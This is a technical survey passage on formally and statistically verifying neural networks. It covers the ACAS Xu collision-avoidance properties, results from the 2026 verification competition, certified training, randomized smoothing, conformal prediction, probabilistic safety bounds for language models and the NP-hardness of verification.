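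These percentages don't carry over to problems in general, because the people who propose instances often remove the easy ones. For two sets of image networks, for example, they dropped every picture that CROWN alone could verify, and SuperSimple duly proved none of the 400 instances there. The sets also differ in size, with a single one supplying nearly a third of all instances, so the official ranking gives each set equal weight. The results for individual sets are more informative than the total:

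| What the networks do | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Classify sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Detect malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Recognise objects from a slightly moved camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99 |
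| Classify photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 |
| Sort small pictures into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Classify small pictures (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Recognise road signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 36 |

α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved, and all but four of them came from seven sets of image networks. Even a solved instance may be bad news about the network. All 36 answers on the road-sign networks were counterexamples, and no tool proved anything about them.

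### The collision-avoidance networks

The aircraft networks show the progress most clearly, and have been a standard test since *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) first verified them. They are part of ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified aircraft electronics. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

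Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. There is a separate network for each combination of the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers picked nine values. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLUs in six layers.

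Earlier developers had tested a related system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties and tried to prove them with Reluplex:

| | Situation | Required output | Result in 2017 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 |
| 2 | Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
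| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved for 1 | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timeout | |
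| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Violated by 1 | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder near, last advice weak right | Strong left | Proved for 1 | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, last advice strong left | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 6 |

The verification took about ten days of computing, not counting the five timeouts. Property 2 was violated because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later found to be acceptable, so property 2 did not correctly specify what people wanted. The violation of property 8 was a real fault. Reluplex found an input where the network's output differed from the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

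The 2026 competition checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances. Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours on each network for which it proved property 1, while PyRAT proved it for each of the 45 networks in under three seconds. Faster hardware explains some of this, but nnenum also proved all 139 true instances without a graphics processor. The tools found 47 violations, and the other nine properties account for only 46 of them, so property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, is false.

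The ten properties constrain the advice in particular situations but do not rule out a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their results with a separate proof that following the advice keeps aircraft apart.

### What makes an instance hard

For a given network, verification time depends heavily on the size of the region. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one ACAS Xu network, using balls of increasing radius around the same input. Reluplex took 6 seconds at radius 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, at 0.1. In a larger region, each neuron's input can take a wider range of values, so more neurons have ranges that include zero, which makes them unstable.

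SuperSimple's results show the same effect. Property 3 covers only intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3 degrees of straight ahead, and SuperSimple proved it for more than half of the networks. Property 1 covers every direction and heading, and SuperSimple proved it for none.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, note that unstable neurons often leave the final bound too loose to use. One competition benchmark isolates this cause. Its authors, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, take an existing instance and rewrite the network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. A small calculation shows how such a thing is possible. If a neuron's input z always lies between 2 and 6, the neuron is stable and simply returns z. But z also equals

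ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z) + 4

and both of these ReLUs are unstable. Nothing about the network's behaviour has changed, yet a verifier now has two relaxations to deal with where it had none. On this benchmark SuperSimple solved 52 of 120 instances, while the two leading tools solved them all (the rewritten instances had three times the usual time limit).

A verifier doesn't have to split every unstable neuron, since fixing one narrows the ranges of others. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about 10 percent of the ReLUs, the rest became stable.

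When only a few inputs can vary, a verifier can also split the input region into smaller pieces, which makes the size of the network matter much less. One benchmark contains networks with just two inputs and up to 67 million weights, though most of those weights are zero. Five tools solved all 32 of its instances.

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGGNet-16, which classifies photographs and has 138 million weights. These specifications range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. The vision transformers have about 70,000 weights, but α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of 200 pictures when each colour value could change by one brightness step.

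Some of that contrast comes from how the proposers set up the two benchmarks. The time limit averaged 20 minutes per instance for VGGNet-16 and 100 seconds for the transformers, and the transformer benchmark leaves out pictures that simple linear bounds could verify. But transformers, the design behind today's language models, are also inherently harder to verify. Their attention layers multiply together values that all depend on the input, so the verifier has to relax products and other curved functions as well as ReLUs. The proposers had already shrunk these transformers to two or three layers to make them manageable, and the shrunken networks classify only about 60 percent of pictures correctly.

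A tool called ACT, which placed tenth in the main track, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. Ladner and colleagues don't explain how it proved so many more than the winner. The competition penalises a false proof only if somebody produces a counterexample, and the proposers had already removed the images for which an attack found one, so 123 is the safer figure.

The regions in these benchmarks are often tiny. The camera benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an object in a room after the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres, less than the width of a human hair, or turns by 0.00025 degrees. That turn shifts the line of sight by about 0.04 millimetres at a distance of ten metres. A robot's camera moves much more than this between frames.

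The more ambitious sentence benchmark uses sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a human, along with generated rewordings. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark tests whether a small classifier gives the right answer throughout the smallest box around each group of rewordings. In 662 of the 1,080 cases, it does not. Where the proof succeeds, it covers only the classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers. A new rewording is covered only if its numbers fall inside the box.

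### Training a network to be provable

How a network was trained can matter as much as its design, so researchers have developed training methods meant to make the later proof easy. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct category scores badly. Training for robustness aims to reduce the largest loss anywhere in the perturbation ball, but computing that exactly is as hard as verification itself. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the two usual substitutes. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst point that an attack finds, which may underestimate the maximum. Certified training uses a loss computed from bounds, which may overestimate it. The simplest form of certified training, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes these bounds with interval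 arithmetic.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows the difference. Class A is correct and always scores 2.5, class B scores y, and the standard loss for two classes is log(1 + e^(y − 2.5)). At the centre of the square, y is 0 and the loss is 0.08. An attack finds the true worst case at (1, 0), where y is 2 and the loss is 0.47. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 on y, and therefore a loss of 1.70.

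Training that reduces the interval loss favours networks for which intervals are accurate. One such network computes y = ReLU(2x₁) with a single neuron. Its interval bound is exactly 2, so its interval loss is only 0.47, and intervals, the crudest method, are enough to prove the property. But its output no longer depends on x₂. At the point (0, 1), the original network returned 1 and this one returns 0. If x₂ helped to tell the classes apart, the new network is easier to verify but less accurate.

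Pure interval training makes this exchange too readily, and the methods that now do best combine the two losses. MTL-IBP, which Kaulen used to train the networks for one of the 2026 benchmarks, minimises a weighted average:

(1 − w) × attack loss + w × interval loss

With w = 0.1, the example gives 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 1.70 = 0.60. Another method, SABR, computes bounds only for small, carefully chosen parts of the ball. Either loss can be smaller than the true worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the final certificate, because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

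Melis and colleagues report that training with linear bounds consistently gives worse results than training with intervals, even though linear bounds are tighter. One explanation they cite is that the tighter bounds produce a loss with sudden jumps, which is hard to reduce in small steps.

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the network's true accuracy under attack. As *LiST* (2026) explains, the accuracy that survives an actual attack is an upper limit, since a stronger attack might do more damage. The networks in Kaulen's benchmark are among the best certified ones available. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and Ladner and colleagues give the results:

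| Pictures and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

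CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel images in ten categories, such as ships, frogs and lorries. TinyImageNet contains 64×64-pixel images in 200 categories, so a random guess would be right 0.5% of the time.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. These timeouts leave it unclear how robust the wide CIFAR-10 network is at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is lower than the narrower network's, but if every timed-out image were robust, its figure would rise to 74.6 percent, against 72.6 for the narrower network. Kaulen argues that progress in training is worth little if the guarantees take too much computing to establish, and included some of the timed-out cases in the benchmark for that reason. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the benchmark's 60 instances.

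Researchers are still refining the combined loss. Melis and colleagues replace the attack loss with a comparison to a "teacher", a network of the same design already made robust by adversarial training. The new network learns to answer attacked pictures the way the teacher answers the clean ones. They report state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks, and up to 5.4 percentage points more than when the new network copies the teacher's internal features instead of its answers. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that the best method depends on how much ordinary accuracy you are willing to give up. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best compromises all came from MTL-IBP or SABR, while in another setting plain interval training was best when ordinary accuracy was the priority.

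### Certificates by design on larger images

The other approach is to build networks with a small Lipschitz constant by restricting every layer so that it cannot magnify a change in its input by more than a fixed amount. Certifying an image then requires no search, so there are no timeouts. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of this work.

The main criticism of Lipschitz networks has been that they do badly on large image collections such as ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. *LipNeXt* (2026) addresses this by using networks with a billion or more weights. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet is 8 percent better than that of earlier Lipschitz networks at radius 1 and 3 percent better at radius 36/255, and it kept improving as the networks grew deeper and wider. Earlier designs were harder to enlarge. One ran into numerical overflow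 in the low-precision arithmetic that speeds up training, and another needed computationally heavy calculations with complex numbers.

These radii measure straight-line distance, so they are not comparable with the per-pixel figures in the table. Radius 1 allows an attacker to change one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet picture, the same budget allows each value to change by about two-thirds of one brightness step. A per-pixel ball at 1/255 reaches outside a ball of radius 1. (Randomized smoothing also gives certificates for ImageNet networks, but they hold only with a stated probability.)

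### The cost in accuracy

Ordinary networks classify well over 95 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The networks above, trained to be provable, correctly classify about 84 percent of unaltered pictures at 2/255 and 57 percent at 8/255. For most applications, protection against small changes that an adversary may never make would not justify this loss of accuracy.

Part of the loss comes from the methods. Interval training pushes networks towards simple functions, as in the example where x₂ dropped out. Melis and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks usually have higher standard accuracy and withstand attacks better, though verifiers can rarely certify them. Better verifiers and training should recover some of the loss.

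Some of the loss may also be unavoidable because the categories themselves overlap. Suppose a classifier has to sort objects by one measurement. Type A objects have values spread evenly from 0 to 10, type B objects have values spread evenly from 9 to 19, and both types are equally common. A value between 9 and 10 is equally likely to come from either type, so the best possible classifier is right 95 percent of the time.

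If the answer must also be correct everywhere within 1 of the measured value, a classifier that switches from A to B at 9.5 succeeds only on A objects below 8.5 and B objects above 10.5, which is 85 percent of each type. Moving the switching point helps one type as much as it hurts the other. No classifier can do better than 85 percent here, however it is trained, so certified accuracy can't either. In general, two objects of different types that are closer together than twice the radius can't both count as robustly correct.

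How much this limits image classifiers depends on how often pictures from different categories lie that close together. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so any numerical limit rests on a model of it. Some overlap is plausible on CIFAR-10, where a few of the tiny pictures are ambiguous even to people. But people can still recognise nearly all of them after a change of 8/255 per colour value, which suggests that pictures from different categories are usually much further apart than that. Overlap is therefore unlikely to explain why certified accuracy at 8/255 is only about 35 percent. Much of the gap probably comes from current training methods and the loose bounds they rely on.

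## Certificates that hold with a stated probability

Bound propagation scales poorly to very large networks, and a network needs a special design or special training to have a small Lipschitz constant. A certificate that allows a small chance of error avoids both difficulties, because the verifier only has to run the network many times on random samples. The guarantee can cover an attacker's worst input if the samples are noise the verifier adds, but it usually can't if they represent the inputs the system will meet later.

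### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one with a certified radius. To classify an image, the new classifier makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the original network (the base classifier) on all of them, and gives the most common answer. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 makes a picture very grainy.

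Other researchers had already proved guarantees for this construction, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced them with a stronger one. Suppose the base classifier answers A on a noisy copy with probability pA and gives the runner-up answer with probability pB. Then the smoothed classifier answers A at every input within straight-line distance R of the image, where

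R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99 percent of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − pA, and substituting that value simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). If σ is 0.5 and pA is 0.99, R is 1.16.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues consider an attacker who shifts the image, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. They know only that the base classifier answers A on 99 percent of the original cloud. Of all the regions that contain 99 percent of the original cloud, they look for the one that contains the least of the shifted cloud.

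Such a region should consist of points that are common in the old cloud and rare in the new one. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the relative frequency of a point depends only on how far it lies along the direction of the shift. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. To contain 99 percent of the old cloud, it must extend 2.33σ, or 1.16, beyond the image in that direction. A shift of exactly 1.16 puts the centre of the new cloud on the boundary, so A gets half the votes. Any smaller shift leaves A with a majority, and no other base classifier with the same pA can give A fewer votes after the same shift.

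The argument holds for networks of any size or design. The radius is the largest that pA and pB alone can justify, because the base classifier might have that flat boundary.

For the two-neuron network from earlier, the method certifies almost the full distance from the centre of the square to the decision boundary, which is 1.25. With σ = 0.5, the network outputs A on 99.36 percent of noisy copies, which gives a radius of 1.245. The gap is small because the nearest part of the boundary is a straight line.

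### Estimating the radius

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a real network, so the certifier estimates it. Cohen and colleagues' procedure runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the answer A, then on another 100,000 to count how often the network gives that answer. A standard formula turns the count into a lower bound on pA that has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being too high. If the lower bound is a half or less, the procedure abstains. For the two-neuron network, a typical run would certify a radius of about 1.22 instead of 1.245.

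Certifying a large radius takes far more samples. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same answer, the lower bound on pA is only 0.99993, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.9. A million unanimous copies would raise it to only 2.2. The practical way to certify a larger radius is to add more noise, but the noise also hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was right on 67 percent of unaltered photographs and certified 49 percent at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, it was right on 44 percent and certified 12 percent at radius 3.

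The only random element is the noise, which the attacker can't predict or control. The guarantee therefore covers every input within the radius, including the one an attacker would choose. The 0.1 percent is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise produced too large a radius. *LipNeXt*, which presents a rival method without randomness, argues that even this rate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. But when all copies agree, cutting the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same radius. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy barely depends on the chosen failure probability.

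The more serious objection is that certification takes a lot of computation. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Classifying one without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, though the classifier abstained on 12 percent of photographs. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that a tight certificate usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. Their alternative runs the network once, approximates how its scores would vary under noise, and samples from the approximation. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, it was up to 494 times faster. However, the confidence level then applies to the approximation, so the certificate's reliability depends on how closely the approximation matches the real smoothed classifier.

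A smoothing certificate also leaves several things uncovered:

- It applies to the vote. If a company certifies the smoothed classifier and then deploys the base classifier alone to save time, the certificate is irrelevant.
- An attacker who stays inside the radius can still push the vote close to a tie, so that a classifier working with a limited number of copies abstains.
- The failure probability applies to each image separately. Among 10,000 certificates at 99.9 percent confidence, about ten could be false.

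### Results on ImageNet

A base classifier trained only on clean pictures does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. The best recent results come from cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier.

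A denoiser sometimes misestimates the noise, which distorts the image the classifier receives. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that produces the most misleading distortions and trained the classifier on the distorted images. Their denoiser has 552 million weights and their classifier has 87 million.

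*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) adds a second network that picks the noise level σ for each input, because no single level suits every image. The proof needs σ to stay constant throughout the certified ball, so the method also smooths the second network and certifies its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii, and the two certification steps share the permitted failure probability.

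| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Noisy copies per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per image | 10,000 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The last row comes from only 100 test images, so each figure could easily be off by nine points in either direction. Sun and colleagues' row describes one system at all three radii, which makes it look worse than it is. They also tested an ordinary denoised classifier with σ fixed at 0.5. It did better at radii 0.5 (64.4 percent) and 1 (52.4 percent) but certified nothing at radius 2, because with that much noise the certified radius can't exceed 1.6 even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label. Choosing σ per image is a compromise between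 classifiers with different fixed values of σ, and it adds about 60 percent to the running time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches an error margin to a network's output without analyzing the network's internals. It needs a calibration set of cases with known answers, none of them used in training, and a score that is high when the network does badly on a case. For a classifier, the score could be 1 minus the probability the network gives to the correct category.

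Suppose there are 999 calibration cases and the target is an error rate of at most 5 percent. The method takes the 950th smallest of the 999 scores as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.93, then for a new picture the method returns every category that the network gives a probability of at least 0.07. The correct category will be in that list at least 95 percent of the time.

To prove this, we rank the new case's score together with the 999 others. If the new case is no different in kind from the rest, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (leaving ties aside). The score is at or below the threshold when its rank is 950 or lower, which has a probability of 950 in 1,000.

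The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this assumption. The guarantee holds even if the network is very inaccurate, but the lists will then be long and useless.

The 95 percent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. With 999 calibration cases, the true coverage of any particular threshold will usually be between 93.6 and 96.3 percent.

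Averages can also hide a group of cases where the method does badly. Suppose 90 percent of a traffic camera's pictures are taken by day and 10 percent at night. If the lists contain the right answer for 98 percent of daytime pictures but only 68 percent of night pictures, overall coverage is 95 percent and the guarantee holds. If half the pictures are taken at night in winter, coverage drops to 83 percent. The winter pictures aren't exchangeable with the calibration pictures, so the theorem no longer applies, and nothing in the method's output would reveal the change. Calibrating separately for day and night would fix this problem, but only if somebody thought of the distinction beforehand and collected enough night pictures.

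The verifier NNV applies the same idea to perturbation balls. In Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, the developers recommend this mode for problems where an exact or over-approximate proof is intractable. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes the basic recipe:

1. Draw random inputs from the ball, run the network on them, and use the outputs to fix the rough position and proportions of a box.
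2. Draw a second, separate batch, and score each output by how far it falls outside the box's proportions.
3. Sort the scores and enlarge the box to the appropriate rank, as above.

The result is a box that has, say, a 95 percent probability of containing the output for a random input from the ball. The verifier checks whether the whole box satisfies the specification. The work hardly depends on the network's architecture, since each sample takes one run.

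Here the input is drawn at random from the ball, whereas an attacker chooses it deliberately. Bollig's second network, which approximates a maximum, violates its specification on a wedge that covers about 4 percent of the square. A certificate that at least 95 percent of random inputs satisfy the specification would be correct, even though the network violates it on that wedge.

The gap between the effects of random and deliberately chosen changes becomes very large when an input has many values. Suppose a classifier adds up 3,072 pixel values and switches its answer when the total passes some threshold. An attacker who raises every pixel by ε raises the total by 3,072ε. Random changes of up to ε per pixel mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 32ε. If the threshold is 1,000ε away, the attacker needs only about a third of the permitted change, while no feasible number of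 random samples would cross it.

Randomized smoothing also samples at random, but it doesn't have this weakness because it certifies the vote instead of the individual answers. The deployed classifier uses the same noise as the certification, and an attacker's shift can change the vote by only a limited amount for any network.

### Counting failures

The simplest statistical certificate for any system comes from running it n times without a failure. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when p is 3/n. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, at least 95 percent of such tests would catch a failure. So n trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

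If there are a few failures, the Clopper–Pearson interval, a formula from 1934, does the same job. Ten failures in 3,000 trials give an upper limit of just under 0.6 percent. (The version in Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, divides the 5 percent between a lower and an upper limit, so there a clean run gives 3.7/n.)

A run of 3,000 trials without a failure shows that the failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent. Over a million actions, that bound still allows up to 1,000 expected failures. For example, a system that fails once in 10,000 actions has a 74 percent chance of passing all 3,000 trials, and would then fail about 100 times in a million actions. To show with the same confidence that the expected number of failures is below one, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure, three times the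 number of actions the system will take.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that later actions come from the same source. An adversary breaks the second assumption. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes an agent issue a fraudulent refund. A test with 3,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds such a prompt can send it every time, which raises the failure rate on that attacker's requests to 100 percent. If such attackers send one percent of a million requests, the agent will issue 10,000 fraudulent refunds, ten times what the certificate seemed to allow. More random trials don't help much, because the attacker isn't sampling from the same source.

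### Language models and distributions of prompts

Statistical certificates are still the most common kind for large language models. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are the strongest guarantees attainable in real deployments, because verifiers that analyze a network's internals scale badly and need weights that many companies keep secret.

There are two distinct sources of chance. Prompts vary from user to user, and the response to the same prompt can also vary, because a language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to probabilities it has calculated.

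Chaudhary and colleagues deal with the first. Their programming language, Lumos, lets a tester define a distribution of prompts precisely enough for a program to draw independent samples from it. One application tests models that answer questions about pictures. The program picks the elements of a street scene, a driving simulator draws the view from the car, and the model answers a question such as whether a right turn is possible. Because the program specifies what is in the scene, checking the answer takes only a text comparison. The models always gave their most probable response, which removes the second source of chance.

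In tests of 200 scenes each, Qwen2-VL, a model with 7 billion weights, answered the right-turn question correctly in 78 to 88 percent of clear-weather scenes but only 3 to 10 percent of scenes with heavy rain, with 95 percent confidence. The road was clear in every scene. But both models in the study did better in heavy rain when the question was whether the car needed to stop. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models, but they show how much a certificate depends on the distribution of scenes. Testing only in clear weather would have missed Qwen2-VL's failures on the right-turn question in heavy rain.

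Nazeri and colleagues study the second source of chance, for one fixed prompt at a time. In their example, samples at a low temperature (a setting that favours the most likely tokens) contained no harmful responses, so the lower limit on the probability of harm was zero. The same model and prompt produced four harmful responses at a higher temperature. To find rare harmful responses more efficiently, they shift the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful text. They then calculate the probability that the unmodified model would write each harmful response, and add these probabilities. The sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search works poorly.

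*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt is acceptable. Its verifier treats the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. It repeatedly takes the most probable response it has not yet checked and either extends it by one token or, if it is complete, runs a checking program on it. If responses with a total probability of 70 percent have passed the check, 20 percent have failed, and 10 percent remain unchecked, the chance of an acceptable response is between 70 and 80 percent. The verifier does no sampling at this stage, so the bounds have no confidence level attached. Like branch and bound for image networks, the procedure gives a valid answer whenever it stops.

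To reach a conclusion about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues combined ordinary requests with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour, and drew 300 such prompts at random for each of three tasks. They counted a prompt as risky if the verifier proved that the response would fail the check more than 10 percent of the time. They tested five open models with between 4 and 70 billion weights:

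| Task | What counts as a failure | Prompts that are risky, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | The response contains an address from a leaked company archive | At least 42% for every model |
| Program code | A scanner finds a known insecure pattern | At least 27% for every model, and at least 46% for Llama-3.3-70B |
| Toxic language | A classifier rates the text as toxic | From at least 14% (Qwen3-4B) to at least 83–90% (three other models) |

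These certificates mostly establish that a model is unsafe. On the toxicity task, the verifier proved 142 of the 300 prompts safe for Qwen3-4B and 54 risky, and left 104 undecided. For Qwen2.5-14B it proved none safe. Its tree search certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts on this task as a simpler verifier that added up the probabilities of randomly drawn responses, with less than a quarter of the computing.

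The tree search takes about two minutes per prompt, but the responses were very short, at most 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the others. The number of branches grows rapidly with length, so the method isn't ready for page-long answers. It also needs the model's exact probabilities, which rules out most models available only as a paid service. The results hold only for the temperature that Wadhwa and colleagues used.

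All of this work depends on a program or person to decide which responses are bad, since nobody has a formal definition of harm. When that judge is a language model, its mistakes affect the certificate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a way to certify models with an imperfect judge by comparing the judge's decisions with human labels, and warns that any bias in those labels carries over into the result.

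The certificates are also easy to invalidate. According to *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), a guarantee about a judge holds for one combination of the model it judges, the sampling settings, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the distribution of prompts. Changing any of them requires a new calculation on freshly labelled examples. The distribution may include jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), but the guarantee then covers only the jailbreaks included. Chaudhary and colleagues describe an earlier certificate that uses an adaptive attacker, which asks a milder question when the model refuses and moves closer to the harmful goal when the model complies. The certificate still covers only this attacker, and a cleverer one may do better.

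Randomized smoothing can cover all attackers within a limit, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to text. The limit restricts how many tokens an attacker may change or what they may add to the end of a harmful prompt. The method makes a million random variations of each prompt, cleans them with another language model, and counts how many a detector recognises as harmful. Each certificate covers only the detection of that one prompt. The full set of experiments, with 50 prompts per configuration, took about two weeks on eight data-centre graphics processors. The 99 percent confidence applies to each prompt separately, so the probability that all 50 certificates are correct is only guaranteed to be at least 50 percent.

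## Why a large network cannot be verified as a whole

Testers check large models on samples of inputs because exact proofs require too much computation as networks grow. Better relaxations and faster hardware have made it possible to verify larger networks, but there is a mathematical reason to expect that some limit will always remain. A neural network can encode a hard logic puzzle, so a program that could quickly verify every network could also quickly solve every such puzzle.

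### A logic puzzle inside a network

The standard puzzle, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or", such as (a or not b or c). With 100 variables there are 2^100 choices, about 10^30, and every known method for 3-SAT takes exponentially long on some lists of clauses.

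To turn a formula into a network, write true as 1 and false as 0. The clause (a or not b or c) fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. In that case the expression

1 − ReLU(b − a − c)

equals 0, and for the other seven combinations it equals 1. Every clause has an expression of this kind. If a formula has m clauses, their expressions add up to m when the choice satisfies the whole formula, and to less than m otherwise.

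However, network inputs can be fractions, and then the trick fails. Philipp's four conditions from the first section (x or y; x or not y; not x or y; not x or not y) can't all hold. Their expressions add up to 4 − |x + y − 1| − |x − y|, which is 3 for every choice of 0s and 1s. But at x = y = 0.5 the sum is 4, so these fractions seem to satisfy all four conditions.

The cure is to subtract a penalty for each variable:

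x − ReLU(2x − 1)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the penalty rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0, so on that range it is zero only when x is 0 or 1. With the two penalties, the example's output never exceeds 3 on the square. In general, no clause adds more than 1 and no penalty is negative, so the output reaches m only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

The specification that the output stays below m for all inputs between 0 and 1 holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A sound and complete verifier would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution, because a proof of the specification would mean that none exists and a counterexample would be one. The network is also small, needing only a single hidden layer with one ReLU per clause and two per variable.

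A yes-or-no question is an NP problem if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every NP problem. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and so is reachability, the question of whether any allowed input to a network gives an output in a given set. Verifying a network means determining whether no such input exists, so a fast method for either reachability or verification would solve both. Most experts believe that there is no fast method.

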